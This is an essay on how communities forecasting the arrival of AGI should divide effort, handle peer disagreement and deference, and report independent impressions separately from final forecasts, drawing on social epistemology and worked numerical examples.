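Ord thinks some projects lose little of their expected value to the chance that AGI arrives before they have an effect. A book takes about five years to plan, publish and have an effect. He gave transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. A new research field or organisation takes longer to establish but can grow for decades. He mentions AI governance, which hardly existed as a field when he first heard of it about ten years earlier and now employs hundreds of people. He guessed that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines.

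He also thinks the world would be different if advanced AI arrived later, with other companies in the lead, other governments in power and perhaps high unemployment. People who prepare for 2035 should therefore avoid plans that depend on today's politics, and avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens before then.

A commenter agreed that forecasts should be wide but thought most people should still work on short timelines. He gave full automation of AI research a 25% chance within two and a half years and 50% within five. He thought work aimed at an early date does more good because fewer people are doing it, an early arrival is more dangerous, and it is easier to plan for a world like the present one. He also argued that such work usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work designed for a late date is less useful if AGI comes early.

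Greater leverage alone doesn't settle the matter, because extra effort on the same problem usually adds less and less. Suppose that ten teams can prepare for early or late AGI, that each is equally likely, and that success matters three times as much if AGI is early. In either case, *n* teams who have prepared for it have a 1 − 0.5ⁿ chance of success. If a success in the late case counts as 1, the results are:

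| Division of the ten teams | Expected value |
|---|---|
| All prepare for early AGI | 1.50 |
| Six for early, four for late | 1.95 |
| All prepare for early AGI, and their work is just as useful if it comes late | 2.00 |

The six-and-four split is best if work for one case is useless in the other. If early work is fully useful in both cases, nobody should prepare specially for a late date. If each early team counts as half a team in the late case, the best split is eight and two. So the commenter's claim that the work carries over matters more to his conclusion than his claim about leverage. Some technical safety research probably does carry over, but preparations that depend on who is in government probably don't. If each extra team added as much as the first, though, leverage alone would justify putting everyone on the early case.

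Another commenter doubted that the community was prepared for an early date even now. He had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than AI alignment if AGI came soon. He and Ord may both be right, since a community can neglect the early case in some fields and the late case in others.

Funders can undermine a good division of effort among researchers. One advocate of research to enhance human intelligence, which would take many years to have an effect, says that more than five funders in or near the community all dismissed the subject because timelines are short. Each funder may have sensibly judged that work with earlier results was the best use of its next grant. But if they all rely on the same date, nobody funds work that would matter if that date is wrong. This is one account from someone with a stake in the subject, and the funders may have had other reasons.

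### Acting on one's own impression

People can also divide their work without anyone planning it. A forum user argued that if people chose work based on their independent impressions, the community's choices would roughly match its combined belief. Suppose that 50 of 100 researchers expect AGI before 2030, 30 expect it in the 2030s and 20 expect it later. If they each prepare for the period they think most likely, they split 50–30–20. If they each adopt the combined view and prepare for its most likely period, all 100 prepare for AGI before 2030.

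Having each person act on her own impression divides a group's effort only if people disagree. Suppose 100 people each privately give a 60% chance to AGI before 2030 and 40% to a later date. If each acts on her own impression, they all prepare for the early date. Similarly, if the members of a community have already moved towards the views of the same few forecasters, there will be little variety in what they work on, even if everybody sincerely follows her own judgement. Dividing effort in proportion to the group's combined belief may also be wrong if success matters more in one case than in another.

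The same user gave two further reasons for acting on one's own impression. People understand their own views in more detail than borrowed ones, so someone acting on a borrowed view is more likely to do something that the person they deferred to would think pointless. People may also work harder on a plan that makes sense to them.

The main reply was that people differ in their skills. Suppose Rosa thinks technical research matters most and Sven thinks policy does, but Rosa is much better at policy and Sven at research. If they respect each other's judgement, both may do better if Rosa works on policy and Sven on research. It would also be wasteful for everyone to form a detailed view on every question that bears on their career. People can avoid crowding into the most likely scenario by treating the community's work as a portfolio and asking which part is short of people.

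To do that, they need to know what everyone else is doing. The user who began the discussion proposed following the combined view when there is an incentive to, such as a job offer, because the incentive suggests that somebody with a better overview has seen a gap. This is good advice if employers and funders have that overview. If they all expect advanced AI at the same date, their offers will draw people towards work that already has plenty of people.

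Acting on one's own view leads to disasters as well as successes. A forum user who thought that effective altruists deferred too much praised projects whose founders had gone ahead against the advice of experienced people. The two examples were Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps people start charities, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022 and whose founder was later convicted of fraud.

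Another proposal is to give people different roles. Explorers look for ideas that others have missed, so they should try not to believe the same things as everyone else. Decision-makers, who allocate money and staff, need accurate beliefs more than original ones and should defer whenever someone else knows better. Forecasters try to produce estimates that others can safely adopt. The same person may explore on one question and defer on another.

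On this view, nobody should treat a decision-maker's date as independent evidence, since she may have got it from the people who are now asking her. Readers who took Cotra's 2050 for "the Open Phil view" were treating a funder as a forecaster. An explorer may assume that AGI will come in 2045 in order to find out what would be worth doing in that case, so listeners shouldn't average her date with real forecasts.

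Explorers don't have to believe in what they explore, although they may find it hard to spend years on an idea they think is probably wrong. Kitcher thought that someone who cared only about having true beliefs herself would have no reason to do this, and that a reason could come only from knowing what everyone else was working on. Nobody seems to have tested whether people keep to such roles, or whether decision-makers listen to explorers. A funder could test this by paying a few people to work on dates that its forecasters consider unlikely. It would have to judge them by what they found out, since it would expect most of those dates to be wrong.

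## Whether benefit to the group can justify one person holding firm

A community can gain from having someone work on an unpopular date for AGI, whatever that person believes. One could argue for something stronger: a person whose peers disagree with her may go on believing her own date, because a community in which everyone gave way would be worse at finding the truth. The argument runs as follows:

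1. If everyone in a group conciliates, the group loses diversity of opinion and becomes less accurate.
2. The group's accuracy matters epistemically, meaning for the sake of knowledge and not only for some practical purpose.
3. If holding a belief makes the group more accurate, that gives a person an epistemic reason to hold it.
4. So a dissenter may sometimes hold firm and be rational.

### What conciliation costs a group

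Suppose six forecasters compare their predicted dates for advanced AI and all move to the average. As with the shared guesses in Lorenz's experiment, the spread disappears and the average is no more accurate. A newcomer who meets them afterwards hears the same date six times and can't tell that they ever disagreed. She could have known if someone had published the original dates, so this information is lost because the forecasters report only their revised beliefs.

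Conciliation doesn't have to change what anybody studies. In Zollman's model, early agreement is harmful because each researcher tests only the treatment she currently thinks is better. Researchers who were willing to test the other treatment anyway could share an opinion without this harm. People often report and act on only their final beliefs, so conciliation probably does reduce diversity somewhat in real groups. But a group could change those habits without asking anyone to hold firm.

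Disagreement seems to help some research. Will Fleisher's *Rational Endorsement* cites a study by Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt of a dispute about small skeletons found on the Indonesian island of Flores. Some palaeoanthropologists think the skeletons belong to a separate human species, and others think they are modern humans with a growth disorder. Each side looked for new evidence, re-examined old assumptions and had to answer objections it might have preferred to ignore. This is a single case, and nobody knows how the field would have done if it had agreed early. A group whose members never changed their minds would also gain little from discussion.

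A group's accuracy can mean how close its members' beliefs are to the truth now, or how close they will get eventually. Members who move toward each other's views usually make the group more accurate now, but a stubborn minority may make it more accurate eventually. A community that expects AGI within five years has less reason to give up accuracy now for accuracy later.

### Useful beliefs and supported beliefs

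The philosopher Roderick Firth objected in 1981 to counting a belief's good effects as reasons to hold it, and Selim Berker later sharpened his example. An atheist scientist wants a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. He lies so badly that he could get the money only by sincerely believing in God. The grant would let him replace many false beliefs on important subjects with true ones. If only the number of true beliefs mattered, he should convert. But nothing in the story makes God's existence more likely, so the belief would still be irrational.

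Suppose a forecaster believes AGI will arrive in 2045 because her community needs someone to hold that view. That need is a fact about her community, not about AI. If everyone around her had expected AGI in 2045, the same reasoning would have led her to believe 2030. Her reason would support either date, depending on what the people around her think, so it isn't evidence for either.

Epistemic consequentialists, who judge beliefs by how well they promote goods such as truth, have several replies. One is Alvin Goldman's reliabilism, which counts a belief as justified if the process behind it tends to produce true beliefs. Coming to believe in God because one wants a grant is not such a process, so a reliabilist needn't approve of the scientist's conversion.

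Berker argued that reliabilism still allows bad trade-offs. He imagined someone who believes that every whole number he considers is not prime. Primes are rare among large numbers, so he is nearly always right, but he seems to have no justification for any of these beliefs. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij and Jeffrey Dunn replied in 2014 that this trade-off is acceptable and that reliabilism survives Berker's objections.

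Even if reliabilists are right, their view doesn't help the dissenter, because believing whichever date one's community neglects is a poor way to find out when AGI will arrive. Reliabilists avoid Firth's problem by not counting a belief's effects on other beliefs, and those effects are the only benefit the dissenter has to offer.

A consequentialist can instead accept that the scientist has an epistemic reason to believe in God. Brian Talbot has defended reasons for belief that promote truth without being evidence. This position is consistent, but because such a reason is not evidence, the scientist could not offer it to a colleague as grounds for thinking that God exists, and the forecaster could not use it to persuade anyone that 2045 is the right forecast.

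Defenders of steadfastness in debate have a better case, because the benefit concerns the same question. They often cite a puzzle with four cards showing E, K, 4 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number behind it. The answer is E and 7, since a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people get this wrong alone, but groups that argue about it do much better. People look harder for arguments that favour their own side and for faults in the other side, so two people who disagree divide the work. If both move towards the other's view at the start, neither has much motive to do their half. Some philosophers conclude that the prospect of a better answer gives each person an epistemic reason to stay confident.

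This trade-off is more attractive than the scientist's because the person who holds firm may herself end up with a better-supported belief on the same question. But the prospect of learning more doesn't make her initial position more likely to be true. She also loses this reason for holding firm once the debate has served its purpose, and people may be able to argue just as hard without being confident.

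### When good groups have poor reasoners

Philosophers may be wrong to judge a way of forming beliefs by how well it would serve someone working alone. In *The Independence Thesis*, Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011) examine whether a method can be good for individuals but bad for groups, or the reverse. In their model, which resembles Zollman's, researchers choose which theory to test and share results with their neighbours. A method succeeds if the probability that a researcher is testing a best theory approaches one in the long run.

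A research method that works for someone alone can fail in a group. Suppose a researcher usually tests the theory that has done best so far, but in round *n* picks a theory at random with probability 1/*n*. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so she keeps testing the other theories and eventually settles on the best. Now suppose she experiments less when she sees more evidence, so that with two neighbours who test as often as she does, and three times as many results to look at, the probability falls to 1/*n*³. The sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + … never passes about 1.2, so after the first round she can expect to make only about 0.2 more random tests in her whole career. If her neighbours do the same, all three may settle on a worse theory, because each experiments less in response to the others' results.

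Other methods work well for a group even though they would work badly for a researcher on her own. Suppose each researcher has a favourite theory, which she tests with probability 1/*n* in round *n*, and otherwise she tests whatever has done best so far. Working alone, she can easily get stuck, because she never tries anything else. But if every theory is somebody's favourite, and results can spread between the researchers, they all end up testing a best theory.

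Mayo-Wilson and colleagues also considered methods that succeed whatever a person's neighbours do, and proved that any group whose members all use such methods will succeed too. So the same method can sometimes serve both a person and her group.

Mayo-Wilson and colleagues' result supports giving every serious theory a patient advocate, but it gives the advocate no reason to be confident, because their model covers what researchers test and deliberately leaves out what they believe. A researcher with a favourite theory need not think it true, and she spends less and less of her time on it as results come in. The model's guarantees also hold only in an unlimited long run, which people who expect AGI soon may not have.

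In *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, Rich and Liu (2024) are sceptical of claims that real groups do well because their members are irrational. They suggest treating information cascades as a cooperation problem. On that reading, a dissenter such as Grace, who followed her own signal so that the people after her could learn from it, may have been reasoning well.

A commenter on Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) described a similar conflict in an unpublished simulation. People guess a cow's weight one after another, and each guess is a weighted average of the person's own observation and the crowd's average so far. If the group's rule gives the crowd less than about 78% of the weight, each person does better by breaking the rule and copying the crowd completely. But people who do this add no information to the average. The commenter compared the situation to a prisoner's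 dilemma, in which each person gains by not cooperating but everyone is worse off if nobody cooperates. The 78% figure depends on the simulation's assumptions. Still, a person can help the crowd by including her observation in the guess she reports, even if she doesn't believe that guess.

Juries have the same structure. If eleven jurors are each right 60% of the time and judge independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. Each juror should therefore trust the majority's verdict over her own, but the majority is this reliable only because each juror votes on her own judgement. Marc-Kevin Daoust argues in *Should Agents Be Immodest?* that people who cooperate in settings like this may rationally doubt that their own standards are among the best available.

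### Believing one date and defending another

People who agree on a belief still have to choose what to do. For example, six forecasters who accept the same arrival date for advanced AI can each choose a different project. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on disagreement notes that a dispute about action can be restated as a dispute about what to believe, but that it still requires a choice.

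Fleisher builds a theory on this gap. His example is Ellie, an entomologist who studies a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think the colours warn predators that the moth is toxic. Ellie agrees, but she takes up a newer idea, that the colours are signals between moths, because few people are working on it. She gathers evidence for it, defends it in print and plans her research around it, though away from work she admits that she doesn't believe it.

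Fleisher calls this attitude endorsement. Someone who endorses a theory is ready to assert it, feels obliged to defend it, reasons from it within her field and sticks with it through setbacks. She must not know that it is false, but she may think it improbable. People should base their beliefs only on reasons for thinking them true, but they may also base endorsement on what is good for inquiry. If one theory is 80% likely to be true and its rival 20%, everyone should accept those probabilities, but some people should still endorse the rival.

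Fleisher doesn't count every useful effect of endorsing a theory as a reason to endorse it. If endorsing a theory meant working in a laboratory near a good sandwich shop, and eating well helped a researcher think, that benefit still wouldn't be a reason, because it doesn't meet the standards of the field. How much a person's work would add to a neglected project does count. Kitcher considered a similar way of reconciling individuals with their communities and dismissed it as "redefinition". Fleisher answers that treating endorsement as a separate attitude explains how good researchers behave, and does more than rename the problem.

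The argument from group benefit mostly works if it is about what a forecaster endorses rather than what she believes. She may have an epistemic reason to champion a forecast of 2045 because nobody else does, even as her belief moves towards her peers'. However, endorsement brings only the benefits that don't depend on sincere belief. Fleisher suggests that the atheist scientist could endorse theism, but in Berker's version that wouldn't get him the grant, because the organisation would see that he didn't believe.

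Applying the idea to forecasts also raises a question of honesty. In *A Defense of Endorsement*, Fleisher argues that researchers who assert theories they don't believe are not deceiving anyone. That is plausible at a seminar, where people know that colleagues defend ideas they are unsure of. But readers usually assume a published median is what the forecaster believes, and some will plan careers around it. A forecaster who wrote "my median is 2045" without believing it would mislead them, but could avoid this by writing "this is the best case for 2045" instead.

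It is also unclear when a person should stop holding firm. Fleisher wants endorsing a theory to become more attractive once someone has committed to it, so that she won't drop a demanding project at the first strong objection. In the model of Mayo-Wilson and colleagues, a researcher's special loyalty to her favourite option fades instead. Fading loyalty seems safer for AI timelines. Nobody can know that a forecast of 2045 is false until AGI arrives or 2045 passes without it, so a rule that lets people endorse anything not known to be false would let them defend that forecast for decades.

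### Whether half-believed research suffers

Ellie's work might be worse than a true believer's. Lewis recommends modest beliefs, but he suspects that most people can't spend their lives on an idea they expect to fail, and that groundbreaking researchers may generally have to be overconfident.

Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey tested a related question in a 2002 experiment with 201 employees and managers. Groups of three decided between alternatives and chose what further information to read. Groups tend to pick information that supports what they already prefer, and real disagreement among the members reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

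However, wanting a conclusion to be false may be enough to sharpen someone's reasoning. Erica Dawson, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan found that people did better on a version of the card puzzle when the rule had an unwelcome implication for them. A forecaster who has spent years arguing for 2045 has a stake in that date even if she now thinks it unlikely. She is in a better position than an appointed devil's advocate because she found the case convincing before she heard from her peers. Neither experiment closely resembles a research career, and nobody seems to have compared believers with half-believers over years of work.

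Working on a theory without fully believing it could even help. Someone who expects her theory to fail has less reason to hide a bad result, and may notice sooner that it is time to abandon the theory.

Her work on the neglected method can help the group even if it is worse than a believer's. In the earlier example of ten researchers and two methods, moving one person from the crowded method to the neglected one raised the group's chance of success by about six percentage points. Even if half-belief made her only a tenth as effective, she would add about 0.6 points, compared with less than 0.1 if she stayed on the crowded method.

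### Grounds for holding firm that need no group

A person may have reasons to hold firm that are unrelated to any benefit to the group. The best-known account of such reasons is Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, which says that what someone should believe after a disagreement depends on both the original evidence and how each person responded to it. Suppose the evidence that Ana and Ben share supports her 20% chance of AGI by 2035, not his 60%. Ana should still move a little, since Ben's opinion is evidence too, but perhaps to 30% instead of the midpoint of 40%. Ben should also move to 30%. Someone who reasoned well can therefore justifiably move less than someone who reasoned badly.

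Ana can't tell by introspection which of them reasoned well, and Ben may feel just as sure as she does. Kelly's view describes what the evidence supports more than it gives her a rule to follow. It also leaves her less room to hold firm as more people disagree with her, because enough independent opinions can outweigh the original evidence. Five forecasters who repeat one source would not outweigh it in this way, because their opinions aren't independent.

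She may also doubt that the others are her peers. Kirk Lougheed (2019) points out that if peers must have exactly the same evidence and abilities, real inquirers seldom qualify, and even slight differences between people could explain why they disagree. But a difference can favour either side, so to hold firm on this ground she needs some reason to think it favours her. Michele Palmira (2019), in *How to Solve the Puzzle of Peer Disagreement*, says that peers who disagree ought to find out more about how well placed each is to judge.

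Philosophers disagree about what a dissenting forecaster may use as a reason to discount the others. A philosopher interviewed by 3:16 AM says this question mainly separates conciliatory from steadfast positions. Suppose she discounts five forecasters because they ignore how long it takes to build robot factories. If they disagree about factories, conciliationists will say she has simply assumed she is right. If she instead discounts them because all five extrapolated the same graph, she is using a fact that they could accept too.

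Whether a forecaster counts as a dissenter can depend on which peers she is compared with. If she says 2045, she is far from colleagues who say 2030 but close to the 2050 median of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, although that panel used a stricter definition of AGI.

Catherine Elgin warns in *Persistent disagreement* that suspending belief whenever peers disagree would leave us without beliefs in vast areas of inquiry. That worry is less serious for forecasters, who can widen their probability distributions instead of having no view.

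### Lewis and Yudkowsky on modesty

Lewis thinks a person should give her own conviction no more weight than that of any one peer, and usually much less than that of experts. He imagines two people who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. They have shared every consideration, but one is 80% sure and the other 40%. An outsider who knows only that they are equally good judges should say 60%. Lewis sees no reason for either of them to say anything else, because nothing about the tree depends on which of the two a person is. Each figure already reflects its owner's reasons, so anyone who moves the average towards her own view counts those reasons twice.

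Lewis recognises that a community whose members only deferred would discover nothing. He proposes keeping two credences, "by my lights" and "all things considered", which correspond to impressions and all-things-considered beliefs on the EA Forum's *Independent impression* page. A person can then investigate her unpopular impression as if it were right while believing that she is probably mistaken. Lewis also doubts that anyone can reliably pick the cases in which to defy a consensus. He thinks even the best contrarians are wrong more often than not, though they are right more often than chance.

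He complained in 2017 that effective altruists and rationalists were overconfident towards outside experts but deferred heavily to a few leaders of their own, which he saw as the worst of both worlds. If he was right, a member who deferred to everyone around her would have been counting the opinions of a few people many times over.

Yudkowsky thinks modesty throws away evidence. People know a great deal about how they reached a view, such as whether they checked for common biases and how their earlier judgements turned out. In his account, a modest person ignores this and considers only how reliable people are who think they have a good method, a group that includes every crackpot. He argues that by this rule the first superintelligent AI would have to conclude that it was a psychiatric patient, because everyone who previously thought they were far more intelligent than any human was wrong.

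He does defer when he has specific evidence that he should. He once spent months writing a lesson about sunk costs, though his colleague Anna Salamon had advised him to improvise one with volunteers instead. The lesson failed. Because she had understood his reasons and still disagreed, he concluded that he was no better than her at judging which of them was thinking more clearly, and he became reluctant to disagree with her in such cases. He also warns, in *Living in an inadequate world*, that sloppy thinkers will find signs of expert failure wherever they look.

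Yudkowsky asked an epistemically modest acquaintance why he didn't believe in God when most people do. Lewis gives theism a probability of about 10%. He gives less weight to the number of believers because they did not reach their belief independently and, like Emrik, he suspects that philosophers of religion are a self-selected group. These corrections are sensible, but they depend on his own judgement about whom to trust. Lewis admits that working out the right consensus can start to resemble the reasoning it was supposed to replace.

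According to Lewis, his disagreement with Yudkowsky comes down to whether experts often go badly wrong and whether a careful outsider can tell when they do. Yudkowsky needs both to be true. A track record could settle both questions. Lewis credits the rationalist community with one big win, on AI, and little else, while a commenter thought its record was strong. Neither Lewis nor Yudkowsky justifies a belief by what the group needs. Yudkowsky would have a forecaster keep her own date for advanced AI because she has grounds to expect it to be more accurate, while Lewis would have her continue her research but give up the date.

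Many philosophers reject conciliationism, so someone who conciliates with them must become less confident that she should conciliate. Lewis responds to this problem by exempting the principle itself from conciliation, which he admits is inelegant. Fleisher, in *How to Endorse Conciliationism*, proposes that defenders of conciliationism endorse it without having to believe it.

### A forecaster at 2045

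Suppose Tessa's own median forecast for AGI is 2045 and five peers each say 2030. Weighting all six dates equally gives (2045 + 5 × 2030)/6, or 2032.5. If everyone's errors are typically ten years and unrelated, that average is her best estimate given these six dates, with a typical error of about four years.

Tessa can conciliate and publish her new date, or hold firm and publish 2045. She can also conciliate but still publish 2045, making clear that it is her own impression. A newcomer then averages the six published dates:

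| What Tessa does | Her typical error | Newcomer's date | Newcomer's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes and publishes 2032.5 | 4.1 years | 2030.4 | 4.6 years |
| Believes and publishes 2045 | 13.2 years | 2032.5 | 4.1 years |
| Believes 2032.5, publishes 2045 | 4.1 years | 2032.5 | 4.1 years |

If Tessa publishes 2032.5, the newcomer gives her evidence a sixth of its proper weight, because five sixths of her new date comes from the others. Holding firm fixes this but makes her own forecast much less accurate. In squared error, the harm to her equals the benefit to 36 newcomers, so she might still hold firm if her audience is large enough. But newcomers benefit exactly as much if she believes 2032.5 and publishes 2045. Helping the group therefore gives her no reason to believe 2045, unless believing it does something that publishing it doesn't, such as keeping her at work on the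 question.

Tessa should suspect that the five identical dates come from a single source, because independent people who are typically wrong by ten years would almost never all name the same year. If they do, the best estimate is halfway between that source's date and her 2045, which is 2037.5, with a typical error of 7.1 years. An estimate of 2032.5 would typically be off by 8.7 years, and one of 2045 by 10.3. So Tessa may have good grounds to stay well above 2032.5, but not to stay at 2045.

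Publishing her own date matters more in that case. A newcomer who sees Tessa's 2045 and knows that the five share a source can average it with 2030 to get 2037.5. If Tessa has published only 2032.5, the same averaging gives about 2031, and the newcomer will typically miss by 9.4 years. The newcomer also can't tell that Tessa once had reasons to expect AGI much later, and so won't know to ask about them.

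### Who should dissent, and how far to trust them

Tessa is a good person to defend the 2045 forecast because she reached it herself. If her group instead picked someone at random to defend a late date, that person's forecast would contain no information about AI, though they might still find good arguments. Relying on volunteers can also fail. If six people who can't consult one another each decide to dissent with a one-in-six chance, there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody dissents and about a one-in-four chance that two or more do. Someone who thinks her group needs a dissenter should first check whether it already has one.

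Holding firm for the group's benefit is easier to justify when the dissenter can recover from being wrong and doesn't control much money. A researcher who spends two years on a forecast that proves wrong has lost two years, but may have produced a useful model. A funder who holds firm on a mistaken date can misdirect many other people's work.

Listeners should discount a date that someone holds because the group needs someone to hold it. Suppose an honest forecaster would predict a late AGI two thirds of the time if it is coming late and one third of the time if it is coming early. If she says "late", a listener who thought a late arrival 50% likely would move to 67%. A dissenter appointed to argue for a late date would say "late" in either case, so her forecast should move nobody. If the listener thinks there is an even chance that the forecaster is an appointed dissenter, he should move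 to about 56%.

It is hard to help a group by adopting a belief for its sake. If a forecaster defends a late date such as 2045 for this reason and the others know it, they will rightly give her date little weight. If they don't know, they will mistakenly treat her date as evidence, and the group's forecast will get worse. Her arguments can still persuade them on their merits, but she has little reason to volunteer the arguments against 2045.

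## Reporting one's own impression apart from one's final forecast

A forecaster who gives an unpopular date for her group's sake misleads anyone who takes it for her best guess. She could instead give two dates, one for her independent impression and one for her all-things-considered view. Other people could then use the first without her having to believe it.

### Where the idea came from

In April 2008 Rolf Nelson, a commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias, complained that there was no accepted term for a person's opinion before she had taken everyone else's into account. Finney (2008) responded the same day in *Naming beliefs*. He thought this kind of belief was arguably more helpful to know than the adjusted one, even for majoritarians, who think people should generally adopt the majority's view. Majoritarians have good reason to agree, because if everyone reports a view that already includes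 the majority's, a count of those views partly repeats the earlier majority view. Finney asked readers for a name. According to the EA Forum's history of the term, Yudkowsky suggested "independent impression" and Anna Salamon seconded it, but no clear consensus emerged.

Salamon and Rayhawk (2009), in *The ethic of hand-washing and community epistemic practice*, explained why a community should care about this distinction. People wash their hands partly to protect others, and Salamon and Rayhawk wanted similar habits that would contain false beliefs even when nobody knows which ones are false. Honesty isn't enough, because people can sincerely pass on carelessly formed opinions. Passing on only what one has checked would be safe but extremely impractical, since nobody can check much. If people keep impressions separate from beliefs, they can use each other's evidence without mistaking their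 own for new evidence when it comes back to them.

Few people used the distinction again until Katja Grace, in *impression track records* (2017), proposed keeping separate track records for impressions and beliefs. She thought people mostly learn each other's final beliefs, because someone whose impression differs from their belief suspects the impression is wrong and doesn't share it.

Deference makes track records misleading. Suppose Clara's dates typically miss by four years and David's by eight. If David adopts Clara's dates, his record will come to match hers, and a newcomer who goes by records will trust them equally. A record of David's own impressions would show that his evidence deserves only a fifth of the weight and hers the rest.

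The norms that people in the community now cite come from Michael Aird's *Independent impressions* (2021). He tries to keep track of his impressions separately from his all-things-considered beliefs, to feel comfortable reporting an impression even when experts disagree with it, and to make clear which he is reporting. He acts on his all-things-considered beliefs. For example, he found it plausible that an unrecoverable dystopia was more likely than human extinction, but few people who had thought hard about such risks agreed. He let their opinion guide his research and career, but kept mentioning his own so that the community wouldn't become too certain and uniform.

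### What goes wrong when people average final forecasts

Suppose five people forecast when AGI will arrive, and four of them trust the fifth, Viktor, more than themselves. Each of the four gives his date a weight of 0.6 and her own impression a weight of 0.4. Viktor says 2030. The others' impressions are 2036, 2040, 2044 and 2050, so their final forecasts are about 2032, 2034, 2036 and 2038.

A newcomer who averages the five final forecasts gets 2034. Viktor's impression has a weight of 1 in his own forecast and 0.6 in each of the other four, so its weight in her average is (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.68. If she averages the five impressions instead, his has a weight of 0.2 and she gets 2040. The final forecasts span only eight years, while the impressions span twenty, so the question looks more settled than it is.

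None of the four has made a mistake. If each of them typically misses by ten years and Viktor by about eight, and their errors are unrelated, then someone who knows only his date and her own should give his a weight of 0.6. But a newcomer who has all five impressions should give his only 0.27, because she also has the other four people's evidence.

| What the newcomer averages | Weight on Viktor | Date | Typical error |
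|---|---|---|---|
| The five final forecasts | 0.68 | 2034 | 5.8 years |
| The five impressions | 0.20 | 2040 | 4.3 years |
| The impressions, with the best weights | 0.27 | 2039 | 4.3 years |

A weight of 0.68 would be about right if Viktor were a specialist who typically misses by ten years and the others were beginners who miss by thirty. It gives a more accurate average than a weight of 0.2 once the others' typical error is more than about 1.8 times his. So a community in which one person knows far more than the rest may do better by averaging final forecasts than by giving every impression the same weight. But it would arrive at the right weight only by luck, because beginners who knew how much better Viktor was would each put 0.9 on his date, and averaging everyone's final forecasts would then give that date a weight of 0.92, which is too high.

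The newcomer could also work backwards from a final forecast to the impression behind it. If someone says 2034 and explains that she put 0.6 on Viktor's 2030, her own impression must have been 2040. If the newcomer has to guess the weight, small errors can shift the result by years. A guess of 0.5 would give 2038, and a guess of 0.8 would give 2050.

### Saying whom one defers to

People rarely know exactly how much weight they give to other people's views, but they can at least name their sources. Clarke's 2022 example sentences show how. One speaker put his own numbers into Cotra's framework, so listeners know that the inputs are his and the structure is hers. Another simply defers to Cotra, so listeners learn something about her reputation but nothing new about AI. A third has no view of his own, and listeners can disregard him.

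Tsvi Benson-Tilsen's *The problem of graceful deference* (2025) argues that much of the harm people blame on deference comes from hiding it. When people asked him around 2016 why he studied decision theory, he gave a long explanation of how it might help make AI safe. The explanation was true, but he now wishes he had started by saying that he worked on it mainly because Yudkowsky did, because it seemed interesting and because he knew maths. He thinks deference to Yudkowsky led the field to put too much into technical research and too little into persuading people not to build AGI. In his view, people could have kept deferring and still avoided this if they had said they were deferring and stayed open to approaches they didn't want to pursue themselves.

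He makes the same complaint about short timelines. Most of the money and effort spent on reducing existential risk from AI rests on the assumption that AGI is less than ten years away, and he finds this consensus somewhat overconfident and less real than it looks. He would like people who believe it only because everyone else seems to believe it to say so, or to name the one or two people they are following. Critics could then argue with those people instead of with what he calls "an amorphous unaccountable ooze".

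Naming a source also lets a listener notice when the source has changed his mind, as Lifland did in November 2026.

Wei Dai, a long-time contributor to LessWrong, objected that the example supports a different remedy, which is for people who plan to spend their careers on the problem to study the strategic questions themselves instead of deferring. He thought Yudkowsky had made strategic mistakes that were visible at the time, such as believing a small team could win a race to build safe AI. Benson-Tilsen replied that he had told dozens of newcomers to stop trying so hard to defer. He was asking how to limit the damage from the remaining deference, since nobody can become an expert on every question that matters to them.

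Dai's point still limits what disclosure can do. If a hundred people say they took their dates from one forecaster, nobody will mistake those dates for a hundred separate forecasts, but the group still has only one forecast to draw on.

*Tools for deferring gracefully*, which Benson-Tilsen published soon afterwards, suggests ways to make disclosure easier. Some communities expect people to defend their claims or drop them, which pushes those who are deferring to invent arguments. He suggests that they name the person they trust and invite the critic to debate that person. They can also say what would make them stop trusting that person. A forecaster who relies on METR might say she would drop her date if METR found an error in its estimate for Anthropic. Anyone who changes a probability because of other people's opinions should also give the probability she started with.

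Sometimes a person can avoid borrowing a forecast. Benson-Tilsen recommends arguing from a weaker claim that one can defend oneself, if it is strong enough for the purpose. For example, someone who wants governments to prepare for AGI may need to argue only that nobody can rule out its arrival within ten years, without giving a median.

A few people who forecast AI already disclose their deference. The commenter on Ord's essay who gave a 50% chance to full automation of AI research within five years added in a footnote that he usually states probabilities somewhat closer to his view before deferring, to avoid cascades. Deferring would widen his distribution, move his median a little later, and raise his probability for very early dates. He could not fully separate the two views, since his own rests on conversations with many people. His stated number is therefore somewhere between an impression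 and a final forecast. It contributes less to a cascade than his final forecast would, but a listener would learn more from hearing both his impression and his forecast.

Cotra, whom forum users named so often in 2022, has written that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers like him at METR and Redwood Research. She explained that they understood the conceptual arguments as deeply as she did and had much more practical experience with the most capable AI systems, which she did not use regularly in her own work. Kokotajlo also said that he was partly deferring to Greenblatt when he chose a growth rate in August 2026. A reader who averaged Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates without having seen either remark could have counted Greenblatt's view twice.

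### What gets into an impression

People can't put other opinions entirely out of mind. A commenter on Grace's post pointed out that his first estimate on any question already includes beliefs he has picked up from others on related questions. He also catches himself adjusting before a conversation begins, for example moving from 20% to 40% because he expects the other person to say 60%. Both influences probably make his impression more accurate but less useful to anyone who wants to combine it with other people's.

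Aird's readers had the same worry. One thought the two views might mix, so that a belief someone adopted only for planning would enter her impression without her questioning it. If a quarter of each impression in Viktor's group is really his date, averaging the impressions gives him a weight of 0.4, which is twice what the newcomer intends but still well below 0.68. Benson-Tilsen lists signs of unnoticed deference, such as linking an idea with a particular person, being unable to recall the evidence for it, or feeling nervous about saying the opposite.

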